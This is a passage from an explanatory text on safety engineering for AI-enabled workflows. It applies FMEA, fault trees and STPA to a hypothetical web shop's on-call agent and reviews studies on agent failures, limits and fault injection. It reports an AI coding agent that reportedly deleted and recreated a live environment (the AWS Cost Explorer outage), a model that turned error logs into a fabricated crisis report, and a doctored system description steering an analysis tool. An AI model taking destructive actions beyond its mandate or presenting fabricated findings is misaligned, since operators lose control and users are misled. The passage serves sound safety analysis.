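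By the same arithmetic, a workflow that runs a thousand times a day takes about 1,900 years to reach an even chance of an accident. Shrivastava and colleagues, quoted by Williams and Yampolskiy, therefore call inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes". To make a decision, an operator needs to know the accident rate and the size of the possible loss, and Perrow's theory doesn't provide either.

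Downer also offers a defence that doesn't depend on coincidence. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) examines an Aloha Airlines jet that lost part of its fuselage mid-flight in 1988. The designers had misunderstood how its aluminium would fatigue under a particular combination of rivets, manufacturing flaws and salty air. The safety tests left out the same conditions, so they could not reveal the mistake. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a reasonable belief that turns out to be false. Every test relies on assumptions about what matters, and testers can't check all of them. This is a stronger case for humility than Perrow's because it implies that some accidents are unavoidable even in a simple system.

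It is also more hopeful, because people can learn from such accidents. The exact coincidence behind a normal accident will probably never recur, but a false belief about aluminium will cause further accidents until someone corrects it. Downer argues that airliners became so safe because engineers investigated every accident over tens of millions of flights and kept to very similar designs, so old lessons still applied. Operators of AI-enabled workflows can copy the investigations more easily than the stable designs. Each time the web shop replaces its model, it has to check again which lessons still apply.

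## Carrying out a hazard analysis of a workflow with loops

In a hazard analysis, engineers look for states that could lead to a loss, before the loss happens. They use several methods, including failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which goes through a system part by part; fault trees, which work backwards from a loss; and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines control and feedback.

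In the web shop's restart loop, each change restarts the servers, slows the page and prompts a larger change. This loop is a hard test for all three methods because every part works as designed.

### Part by part: failure mode and effects analysis

In FMEA, the analyst lists the parts of the system, the ways each part could fail and the effect of each failure. In many versions, the analyst also scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. The shop's table might include these rows (the scores are invented).

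| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics service | Stops sending figures | No alert starts the agent | 8 | 2 | 3 | 48 |
| Agent | Proposes too short a timeout | Some customers can't pay | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Reviewer | Approves a harmful change | The change reaches the shop | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 |
| Deployment tool | Updates only half the servers | Pages behave inconsistently | 4 | 2 | 5 | 40 |

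The analysis is useful because it prompts people to ask what happens when the metrics service stops reporting, and it draws attention to the reviewer. The ranking is rough, though. For example, a failure that scores 10 for severity and 2 on each of the other two scales scores 40 overall, the same as the half-finished update.

The restart loop has no row in the FMEA table because it isn't a failure of any one part. An analyst could add "acts on a reading taken during a restart" under the agent, but only after noticing the loop some other way. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) treats FMEA as a technique for improving reliability and STPA as one for identifying unsafe system states.

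### Backwards from a loss: fault trees

To build a fault tree, the analyst starts with a loss and identifies what could cause it, then what could lead to each of those causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. The analyst then looks for the smallest sets of events that produce the loss.

An hour can pass without orders only if the checkout stops working and no engineer arrives in time. Engineers arrive only if the agent or the reviewer pages them, so both must fail to page. If each independently fails to page one time in 20, both fail one time in 400. But suppose both run on the same model service, which is down 1 percent of the time. A single outage then stops both from paging, and the chance that nobody gets a page rises to about one in 80. FMEA could easily miss this shared cause, since it usually considers failures one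 at a time.

Loops are harder to draw in a fault tree because an event can't be its own cause. Here, the slow page leads to a change, the change to a restart, and the restart to a slow page. The analyst can unroll the loop into rounds, so that the restart in round two causes the slow page in round three, but the tree doesn't show how many rounds to include. Its basic events would also be ordinary, such as a busy afternoon and a working deployment tool, with probabilities close to 1. The tree leaves out the loop gain, which determines whether the slowdown grows.

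In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) set both methods aside for similar reasons when they analysed an AI company's internal coding agent. They objected that fault trees trace harm to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event. This objection is a little strict, since an analyst can put any event in a fault tree. The practical problem is that neither method prompts the analyst to look for the loop.

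### STPA for one action: add or remove servers

STPA, which builds on Leveson's STAMP theory, has four steps, shown here for the on-call agent's power to add or remove servers.

**Losses and hazards.** The shop wants to avoid an hour without orders (L1) and a large bill for servers it doesn't need (L2). Training slides from SREcon EMEA (2025), a conference for engineers who run online services, advise keeping causes and low-level details out of the losses. The shop faces two hazards:

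- H1: the shop has fewer working servers than it needs for the traffic that could arrive. This can lead to L1.
- H2: the shop keeps far more servers running than any likely traffic would need. This can lead to L2.

Stating the opposite of a hazard gives a constraint on the whole system. For H1, the shop must always have enough working servers to handle the traffic that could arrive before anyone can add more servers.

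**Control structure.** The agent proposes a number of servers, the reviewer approves it and the deployment tool applies it. Metrics provide feedback a few minutes later. Thomas (2024) divides a controller into a control algorithm, which selects the action, and a process model, which represents the current state of the process. In the Mars Polar Lander, the algorithm was sound, but the process model showed the spacecraft on the ground while it was still in the air.

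To choose safely, the agent needs to know how many servers are working, how much traffic there is and whether the last change has finished. The shop's metrics cover load times, failed requests and how busy the servers are, but the agent gets no signal that a restart is in progress. Analysts can spot this gap before they consider what could go wrong. If the agent is a language model, its process model (its picture of the system's current state) is also hard to inspect, because the agent infers it from its context on each turn.

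**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst now considers each way in which a command could create a hazard.

| How the command is unsafe | Adding servers | Removing servers |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent doesn't add servers before a rush that will exceed capacity (H1) | The agent keeps the extra servers after a sale has ended (H2) |
| Given | The agent adds servers while the last change is still restarting the shop (H1) | The agent cuts to three servers at night, and nothing will raise the number by evening (H1) |
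| Mistimed | The agent adds servers only after retries have overloaded the database (H1) | The agent removes old servers before their replacements are ready (H1) |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent stops a gradual increase at the first good reading (H1) | The agent removes one server at a time until too few are left (H1) |

The restart loop appears in the "given" row, which prompts the analyst to look for situations in which adding servers might be harmful. The analyst didn't have to suspect the loop beforehand, but did have to think of restarts as one of those situations, which takes knowledge of the shop.

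**Causes.** Google, whose reliability engineers now use STPA, groups the causes into four kinds of scenario. Applied to the restart loop, they give the following:

- *The controller behaves wrongly.* The agent learns that a restart is in progress, but its instructions mention only load times, so it proposes a change anyway.
- *The feedback is wrong or missing.* The load time is a five-minute average, so it stays high after the restart has finished, and the agent acts on a stale figure.
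- *The action doesn't arrive.* The agent withdraws its proposal, but the deployment tool never receives the withdrawal and applies the change.
- *The process responds wrongly.* The deployment tool restarts every server at once, when it should restart a few at a time.

The lost withdrawal and the mass restart can occur even when the agent has chosen correctly. Teaching material from the STAMP Workshop (2026) distinguishes these problems, which lie in the control path or the process, from problems in the controller or its feedback.

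**Constraints.** Each cause suggests a requirement that an engineer can test:

1. The deployment tool refuses to change the number of servers until ten minutes after the last restart has finished.
2. Every metric carries the time of its measurement and the number of servers restarting, and the agent can't propose a change from a figure more than a minute old.
3. The deployment tool checks for a withdrawal immediately before applying a change, and cancels the change if it can't check.
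4. The deployment tool restarts at most a quarter of the servers at once.

Ordinary autoscalers, which adjust the number of servers by fixed rules, already use a version of the first constraint. *Constraints and Controls* (Nolan, 2020) describes one that keeps at least three servers, adds more when processor use passes 60 percent, and waits 120 seconds between changes. That wait would be too short for the web shop, where a restart slows the page for several minutes.

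The constraints need analysing too. If traffic doubles five minutes after a restart, the first constraint blocks the servers the shop needs, which is the hazard in the "withheld" row of the table. A better design would start new servers without restarting the old ones, and would exempt these new servers from the wait. This would remove the link that made the loop amplify.

### Two outages that fit the method

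Google gives the example of one of its own programs, which reduced the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its allowance. In 2021, the program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new quota well below what the service was using. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could object, but it never notified anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

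Google's engineers had paid much more attention to how the program calculated quotas than to where its usage figures came from. They report that, across many analyses, the feedback path is often the less well understood of the two. It isn't clear from the account that the analysis came before the outage, so the case is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence that it works. Although Google doesn't mention an AI model in the program, the lesson about waiting periods still applies. The shop's ten-minute wait protects against the restart loop by itself, but a delay meant for human review does nothing if no one is told about it.

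Nolan describes a 2016 outage at Reddit that involved two controllers, an autoscaler and a configuration program. Engineers switched off the autoscaler during maintenance because its data source would be unreliable. The configuration program switched it back on, and the autoscaler took the site down. The analysis of the web shop should likewise check whether the agent stays paused after the engineer pauses it, since the next alert might start it again.

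### What a full analysis costs

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calculates the workload for a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions. Checking each control action for four kinds of unsafe control action gives 80 candidates, and checking each candidate for four kinds of cause gives 320 scenarios.

This growth is linear, at 16 scenarios per control action, though they describe it as potentially exponential. The web shop has eight control actions: three kinds of change for the agent, two responses for the reviewer and three interventions for the engineer. These give 32 candidates and 128 scenarios. At ten minutes per scenario, the analysis would take about 21 hours, compared with about 53 hours for the larger system's 320 scenarios. Some combinations make no sense and take seconds to dismiss,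 while others need a day of reading code.

The number of combinations grows faster than the number of actions, and twenty control actions form 190 pairs. Two actions that are safe separately can be unsafe together, as the booksellers' pricing rules were. Analysts can't examine every pair at length, so it makes sense to start with pairs that share a loop.

Google reports that its analyses took "engineer-weeks" each and found hundreds of scenarios, which its teams could fix before they caused an outage. It doesn't estimate how many would have caused one if left unfixed.

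### Applications to systems with AI components

The published applications mostly show that the method can be used on AI systems. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The agent can list events, change them and send emails. When a medical appointment clashes with a meeting, it moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why, revealing the nature of the appointment. The harm comes from using the tools in sequence, even though each one works properly.

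The researchers turned the hazards into rules for software outside the agent to enforce. One rule keeps private details out of emails to people who weren't invited to the event. Another requires an email to every attendee after each change. The researchers then checked a formal model of the system. Without the rules, the checker quickly found sequences that leaked private data, and with the rules it found none within the lengths it searched. This result applies only to the model, because the researchers had not yet built the software that would intercept real calls.

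Neither rule limits how often the agent may act. The agent runs after every calendar edit, including the edits it makes when it moves a meeting. If the new time causes another conflict, the agent could keep moving meetings and emailing everyone about each move. A full STPA might well catch this under "continued too long", but the published example traces only the privacy and notification requirements.

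Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. With STPA, they found that staff might stop a misbehaving agent too late because the warning was delayed or the decision procedure was slow. With FRAM, a method that looks for harm from the ordinary variation in how people and programs work, they found a slow loop in which the agent's code enters the company's codebase and the agent later reads that codebase as context for new work. Over months, the tests and documentation come to reflect the agent's judgments, so a systematic bias in those judgments can become part of the checks meant to catch it.

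FRAM seems a useful supplement for loops like this one, where each change is harmless on its own but the accumulated changes are dangerous. But it assumes that technology varies little, an assumption the researchers had to override for an AI agent. They did not confirm any of their findings with operational data, and they expect other analysts to draw different diagrams and identify different hazards from the same documents.

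### Comparisons and missed hazards

Leveson states in slides published by the systems engineering body INCOSE that STPA found more causal scenarios than older methods in evaluations and controlled studies. This is encouraging, but a longer list may include trivial scenarios and still omit an important one.

*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) directly compares FMEA and STPA on the development of text-to-image models. The researchers carried out three analyses with each method, and each analysis took 10 to 12 hours. The same person led all six, which keeps skill constant but lets ideas from one analysis carry over to the next. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, an extended version that also covers how developers build the model. DeepSTPA found hazards that ordinary STPA missed. It also took longer, which did not surprise the researchers because it models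 more control actions.

Comparisons of this kind show which hazards one method finds and another misses, but not which hazards both miss. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly confident that an analysis has missed no significant risk. That is fair, but using a systematic method doesn't justify that confidence either. Measuring what share of hazards a method misses would require a system whose hazards are already known, or years of incidents to compare with the original hazard list. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for AI-enabled workflows.

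The shop can roughly estimate how many hazards it has missed by using a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose two engineers analyse the workflow separately. One finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second engineer found half of the first one's hazards, so if the searches were independent, the second list contains about half of all the hazards, which puts the total at about 60. Together they found 50, so they missed about 10. The true number is probably higher, because people tend to notice the same obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones.

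### Language models as aids

Much of STPA is filling in a large, regular table, an obvious job for a language model. Hong and colleagues, who drew the control diagram for the trail-recommendation chatbot, also used a model to draft the hazards. They identified 1,159 hazards from 20 groups of people the app could affect and 145 possible losses. The model's part of this step took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. With a person supervising, they merged the hazards into 50, including recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas, which they say they would not otherwise have anticipated. People still had to judge which hazards mattered, and the team designed controls for three of the 50.

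Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the control diagram, losses and hazards, and asked for 50 items at a time. They report high accuracy, but earlier studies they cite found that only about half of such output, or less, was correct. Their test counts how many suggestions an engineer accepts as valid, so it doesn't measure what the model left out. Reviewing the suggestions is also tiring. If half of the shop's 128 scenarios were wrong, the engineer would have to reject 64, and the testers' approval of dangerous commands suggests that an engineer might not read the hundredth item carefully.

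A more basic objection is that the tool is itself an AI-enabled workflow and can fail like one. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to its own drafting tool. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls, a report sent out with unresolved errors, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. The paper derives eight rules for running the tool and ties each to a check in the tool's code.

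The tool's most useful feature is a simpler one that stops the model from skipping possible unsafe actions. Ordinary code creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, and the model must either fill the slot or explain why it doesn't apply. The model can still fill a slot badly, and if it leaves a controller out of the diagram, the code creates no slots for that controller.

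When two recent Claude models analysed the tool's design, their output covered all eight rules, while a weaker pair covered three. These figures come from a program that searches the text for set patterns. A language model judge agreed with that program only modestly, at 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers report that an earlier, better-looking result disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings. Applying the method to the tool itself is a good habit, but the review can have the same blind spots as the tool. For the same reason, the shop shouldn't rely on the on-call agent's own model to draft the list of that agent's hazards.

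### Failure taxonomies as checklists

An analyst who is stuck on the causes can consult a list of failures that others have seen. The best known is MAST, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They derived it by closely reading 150 traces, or records of runs, and applied it to more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks, using a language model for most of the labelling. Its 14 failure modes cover poor specification and design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking or ending the work. For example, the mode "incorrect verification" can help the analyst see that the shop's reviewer could wrongly approve anything with a fault that only the metrics would reveal.

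MAST concentrates on how agents work together. Li and colleagues (October 2026) cover a wider range of failures, using 397 records from the research literature and 1,196 from GitHub. They sort the records into 65 types and note the workflow stage and the capability involved, such as reasoning or acting. By their mapping, about two-thirds of the records belong to types that MAST lacks, many of them failures of tools and outside services. When they tested the list on 69 failures from later studies, 68 fitted an existing type.

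The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, offers a shorter list. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe six failure modes that arise between agents under one organisation's control:

- Cascading reliability failures: one agent's erratic mistakes spread and grow through the others.
- Communication failures: agents misread one another, lose information or get stuck in conversational loops.
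- Monoculture collapse: agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Conformity bias: agents reinforce one another's errors and reach a false consensus.
- Deficient theory of mind: an agent works from wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or is trying to do.
- Mixed motives: agents that each pursue a reasonable goal produce a poor result together.

Several items on the list describe loops directly, so the list is useful alongside a control diagram. The report identifies and analyses failures but leaves each organisation to assess their severity. It deliberately excludes agents that belong to somebody else, such as a competitor's pricing program.

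No single list of failure types is enough for a hazard analysis. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each hold private information, and identifies failures with no MAST equivalent, such as an agent never discovering that another has a skill it needs. Shah and colleagues listed 34 fault types and asked 145 practitioners about the list. About 84 percent said it covered the faults they had met, but some wanted more on coordination between agents.

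All these lists also share FMEA's weakness, because they collect failures that happened in a recognisable place. Li and colleagues assign each record one main stage and one main capability. The shop's restart loop doesn't fail in any single place, so whoever recorded it would have to pick one, and the record would leave out the loop. It is therefore safer to draw the control structure first and then use the lists to suggest causes.

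### Why the counts are not failure rates

Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of runs, including successful ones. The taxonomies don't provide this total because they start from failures or public complaints. Li and colleagues searched GitHub for words such as "crash", "timeout" and "loop", which produced about 7,000 hits, and extracted their 1,196 records from 467 issues and code changes. Their data can't include failures that nobody noticed or that companies kept private.

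How often a type of failure is recorded depends heavily on the source. Failures of outside tools and services make up 26.3 percent of the GitHub records but only 2.8 percent of the literature records. Developers report broken connections to get them fixed, while researchers write about planning and reasoning because those are the problems they study. Li and colleagues warn against treating either figure as a measure of how common these failures are.

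The labels also involve judgment. Two people each labelled the same 150 GitHub failures by type, and their agreement was 0.65 on the same scale from chance to perfect. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models acting as judges can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when given identical inputs and definitions.

Some MAST entries aren't reliable signs of trouble. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both failed and successful runs of agents that investigate faults. With one model, Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones, so it is a useful warning. Step repetition appeared in 59 percent of failed runs and 71 percent of successful ones, perhaps because some repetition is a normal part of exploring. An alarm on every repeated step would mostly interrupt work that was going well.

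A rare entry can still be important. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) took random samples from 3,211 failed runs to see how quickly its 26 detailed labels appeared. Samples of 50 runs were enough to find about 81 percent of the labels, but samples of 2,000 still occasionally missed one. Misreading a tool's output was among the slowest to appear, and the on-call agent makes a similar error when it mistakes a restart for a shortage of servers.

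To estimate its own rate, the shop would have to label a random sample of all the agent's runs, including successful ones. Even if 200 random runs contained no misread restarts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 2,000 alerts a year, that would be up to 30 misread restarts.

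## Setting limits, detecting silent failures and investigating incidents

No hazard analysis finds every possible fault, so a workflow also needs limits that work even for faults nobody predicted. A cap of three changes an hour restrains the web shop's on-call agent whether it has misread a restart, relied on an old note or run into a problem that isn't in any taxonomy.

### Where limits belong

The agent can ignore an instruction to make at most three changes an hour, but a deployment tool can block the fourth change whatever the agent writes. A turn limit also has to cover the whole loop, so the shop should count turns per alert rather than per proposal. The figures in this table are invented.

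| Limit | Where the shop enforces it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 turns per alert | Harness | The run ends and the harness pages an engineer |
| $20 per alert, $200 per day | Harness, and the account with the model service | Model calls stop and the harness pages an engineer |
| Three changes per hour | Deployment tool | The tool refuses the change and pages an engineer |
| Permission to change three settings and nothing else | The agent's credentials | The request fails |
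| Only changes the tool can undo | Deployment tool | The change waits for an engineer |

The two spending caps cover different loops. If the agent wrongly closes an alert, the same alert may trigger the agent again a minute later. A hundred such runs at $20 each would cost $2,000 without any run exceeding the per-alert cap.

Limiting how often an agent can make changes gives people time to respond. Suppose each change slows the checkout for six minutes and an engineer needs 40 minutes to answer an alert and pause the agent. With a limit of three changes an hour, the agent can slow the checkout for at most 18 of those 40 minutes, but without the limit it could slow it for all 40.

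Reaching a limit can also be dangerous, because it may stop the agent while the shop is running on only three servers. The deployment tool should return the shop to ten servers whenever the agent stops.

Permissions have to cover actions that look harmless. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent that finished a task and wrote "task complete" notes in HEARTBEAT.md, a file name reserved by the surrounding software. Any text in that file triggered an instruction for the model to reply with a fixed code if nothing needed attention, and another program removed the code from outgoing messages. For 13 hours, the user's messages got no visible reply, although every component was working as designed. The agent's file tools can no longer write to files with reserved names.

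A permission check should also block an action when it can't confirm that the agent has authority to take it. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) reports 100 trials in which an agent's software was given invalid or outdated permissions. A version that blocked actions without confirmed authority stopped all 100, while a version that let them through stopped none. The simplest blocking version was no slower than the unprotected one.

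An operator can widen permissions in stages. Wu built a program that compares the jobs that should be running with those that are. At first it only raised alerts, then it listed the corrections it would make, and after a week without discrepancies it could make them itself. Despite this staging, a bug made routine audits apply corrections, which duplicated entries in the job schedule three times. The audits are now limited to observing.

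### When nobody knows whether an action happened

Undoing an action requires knowing whether it took place. If the on-call agent requests two more servers and the reply gets lost, requesting them again may give the shop four extra servers, while assuming success may leave it with no extra servers. The command "Set the number of servers to twelve" is safer because it is idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing. If a command can't be written that way, the software can attach an identifier that lets the receiver detect and ignore repeats.

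In 200 of Xu's trials, the software crashed partway through an action or received the same action twice. The version with every safeguard never repeated an action's effect, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117 trials. Preventing duplicates doesn't ensure recovery, however. When Xu switched off reconciliation, the step that checks the target system after a crash to see what happened, none of the 100 relevant crashes caused a duplicate, but in all 100 the software couldn't determine whether the action had taken effect.

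With these safeguards, the full version completed about one-seventh as many actions per second as the unprotected one. It also did not mark an action as finished without a saved record, so faults in saving records left 75 of 100 trials unresolved. The web shop makes a few changes an hour, so the delay would hardly matter there, but it might matter for a busy payment service. Xu used saved model responses and a small test database on a single computer, so the results show how the mechanisms behave more than how often they would fail in use.

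### Testing limits by causing faults

A limit that has never been reached may not work. Wu discovered that 67 automated checks had been running an empty piece of code for months because the program that ran them read their instructions from the wrong field. All 67 reported success every time. Wu found the fault by adding a new check, deliberately breaking the rule it was supposed to enforce and seeing the check pass. Every new check in that system must now catch a deliberate violation before anyone relies on it.

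Deliberately causing faults to see how a system responds is called fault injection. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. It marks each affected step in the log, so an investigator can tell planted faults from real ones. On its test copy, the shop could try these:

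- Make the reviewer reject every proposal, and check that the turn limit ends the run.
- Freeze the load time at four seconds, and check that the deployment tool refuses the fourth change.
- Stop the harness halfway through a change, and check that the shop returns to ten servers.
- Disable the usual paging service, and check that an engineer still gets the alert.
- Let the deployment tool report success without changing anything, and see whether anyone notices.

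The last test needs careful interpretation. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran 1,191 trials in *SSCBench* with faults of this general kind, including an airline tool that confirmed a changed booking without changing it. In 44 runs, an agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of these runs, and in the other 27 the agent had already used it. Ignoring evidence and failing to look for it in time need different remedies. To help an agent see the evidence in time, the shop's deployment tool could count the servers after every change and include the number in its reply.

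Incomplete messages are especially hard to detect. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected communication faults into teams of agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7 percent gave no immediate sign. Among failures where part of a message was missing, the share was 76.2 percent. A partial message can look complete, whereas a lost one usually leaves an agent waiting for it. Ordinary code can catch some partial messages by checking that every required field is present.

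Changing the team's layout helped much more than changing the model. With a flat layout, 53 percent of tasks still succeeded under faults, compared with about 3 percent for a sequence or a hierarchy. Most of the advantage came from cases where the agent making the final decision could get the evidence by another route. Switching to the flat layout made 19 to 27 percent of the failed runs succeed, while switching models did so for at most 4.5 percent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) likewise reports that larger models are not more tolerant of faulty tools. These results are another reason to give the shop's reviewer the raw metrics.

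### Eight weeks of silent failures in one system

Fault injection tests how a system responds to problems that someone anticipated. The most detailed evidence here on unanticipated problems is Wu's record of 22 incidents in one system between 9 April and 2 June 2026. The system runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac, uses eight model providers and sends its owner messages and digests. By the end of the study, it had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks. Wu included only incidents that had a full written investigation by the operators and a silent phase, when the system was failing but every automated indicator looked healthy.

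| How the failure stayed silent | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The computer's environment behaved unexpectedly | 1 | A chat program split long messages at an undocumented length |
| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and skipped its filtering for five days |
| Software hid the error or removed its cause | 5 | Three programs in a row reduced "quota used up" to "502: Bad Gateway" |
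| Software turned the error into false content | 4 | A digest reported a crisis that never happened |
| An operator missed a step, or a diagnostic tool couldn't see the fault | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

The silent failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest, a Mac's backups to an external drive kept failing while the operators tested and rejected six explanations. The Mac's security system was denying scheduled programs access to the drive. It was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the operators' software recorded as normal. The tools now record "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

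A person reading the output noticed roughly 70 percent of the failures, often because something seemed slightly off, such as a digest that looked shallow. Software tests caught almost none, because a failure that a test caught at once would never have entered the list. This selection also inflates the share that people noticed. In addition, Wu spent half an hour each week reading the output as a user would, which many operators don't do. The 70 percent figure is therefore good evidence that a careful reader can find failures that thousands of checks miss, but a poor estimate of how often that happens elsewhere.

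Wu also had a language model criticise the previous day's output. The critic found real problems, including a fabrication, but it had two bugs and once wrongly reported that a complete message had been cut off. The shop has a simpler option because it can easily define what its checkout should do. A program could buy a test item every five minutes and raise an alert if the order doesn't arrive. This would catch the short database timeout that improves the average load time by turning customers away.

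Partway through the study, Wu audited the first 15 incidents. The checks already in place would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the cause was in an area that no check had ever covered. Guards added afterwards would block a recurrence in 13 cases, counting those where the guards covered at least half of the problem.

Wu concludes that audits are good at preventing repeats but bad at predicting new failures. The claim about repeats is plausible but easy to satisfy, because people wrote the new guards already knowing about the old incidents. The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 15 incidents exclude any failure that an existing check prevented. The audit therefore can't show how many failures the checks prevented.

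The study covers one system with one owner. The system's two operators, Wu and the AI model Claude, classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude also drafted the paper. The study omits failures that were still undetected when it ended, so the longest may have gone unnoticed for more than 60 days. The same mechanisms seem likely to occur in other systems, since most involve ordinary software, but their frequencies may differ.

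### How an encoding fault became a report of a crisis

Most failures in the table hid an error, but in four incidents the system replaced the error with something believable. Wu traces one of these from start to finish:

1. A nightly job collected material from about 290 notes. One note contained half of a two-part character code, which is invalid on its own.
2. The program that was preparing a request to a language model crashed at that character, so the request was cut short.
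3. The program that received the request rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" (JSON is a common format for data).
4. A logging function printed this message to the same channel that carried the job's results.
5. The next program read everything in that channel and saved the error messages as findings from the notes.
6. A second model call, which was supposed to find themes across the findings, produced an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models.
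7. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

There was no crisis, and no check raised an alert. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". The model had continued the text in a sensible way, as such models do with any text. The most important fix was one short instruction that sent log messages to a separate channel. Wu also cleaned up invalid characters and added warnings to the prompts.

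In another incident, a system alert ended up in the user's chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model answered as though it had a repair to do and told the user to change the Mac's security settings. Wu now removes alerts from the history before passing it to the model, and labels material by how reliable its source is.

Wu considers this class of failure specific to systems with language models, but one of the four incidents weakens that claim. When the model call for a weekly review failed, ordinary code filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had succeeded. So a program can fabricate a result without a model, though a model makes the result more convincing.

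In one job, the prompt warnings reduced the kinds of unsupported claim they targeted by 53 to 92 percent. These figures are based on particular patterns of wording, so they may overstate the fall in false claims. Keeping errors out of the data is the safer fix. If a log search fails with "connection refused", the shop's agent could easily mistake the message for evidence that the database is refusing customers. The harness should mark the message as an error from the search tool, and the reviewer should reject any diagnosis based on a failed search.

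### Separating trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu splits the cause of each incident into three parts. The trigger starts the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing it. The table applies this method to two of Wu's incidents and to the shop's restart loop.

| | Invented crisis | Assistant that stopped replying | Shop's restart loop |
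|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An invalid character in a note | The agent's note in a reserved file | A busy afternoon |
| Amplifier | Log messages shared a channel with data | Text in one file changed every reply | Each change restarted the servers and prompted another change |
| Concealer | Nothing checked where the findings came from | No alarm for empty replies | The metrics didn't show restarts |

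Repairing only the trigger achieves little, because another trigger will occur. Wu fixed a missing line of code in one script, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same fault into eight others. The mechanisms that amplify or conceal faults are fewer than the triggers, and they belong to the system's owner.

When a failure involves a feedback loop, investigators should also ask whether it would have ended once the trigger was gone. In the shop's case it would not have, so the amplifier is also the sustaining effect, and an operator has to break the loop to recover.

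As with STAMP, an investigator can easily find some missing check in hindsight, so calling it the concealer proves little. A replay can test the other two labels. The shop could recreate the busy afternoon on its test copy, using a deployment tool that adds servers without restarting the old ones. If the page still keeps getting slower, the investigator has identified the wrong amplifier.

Wu also recommends that every incident report include how long the failure was silent and who noticed it. In Wu's experience, detecting a silent failure took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it, so a report that includes only the repair time leaves out most of the delay.

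### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, part of AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud, stopped working for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper reported that the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval.

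Amazon denies that AI caused the December outage. It blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the interruption was brief and limited to one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. A spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both accounts.

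The two accounts partly overlap. Amazon said it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", which accepts that they were, and told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In Wu's terms, the newspaper's sources emphasise the trigger, which was the agent's decision, while Amazon emphasises the permissions that let the decision do damage. Both can be part of the cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but we can't tell from a single incident whether a person would have chosen to.

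After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems. Peer review is a sensible remedy even if user error was the cause, as Amazon claims, though The Decoder suggests the two don't fit well together. The dispute matters less for setting limits than for Amazon's reputation, because credentials that didn't permit deletion would have stopped the deletion, whoever decided on it. A second approval might also have stopped it, if the reviewer had read the request.

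### Finding the faulty step automatically

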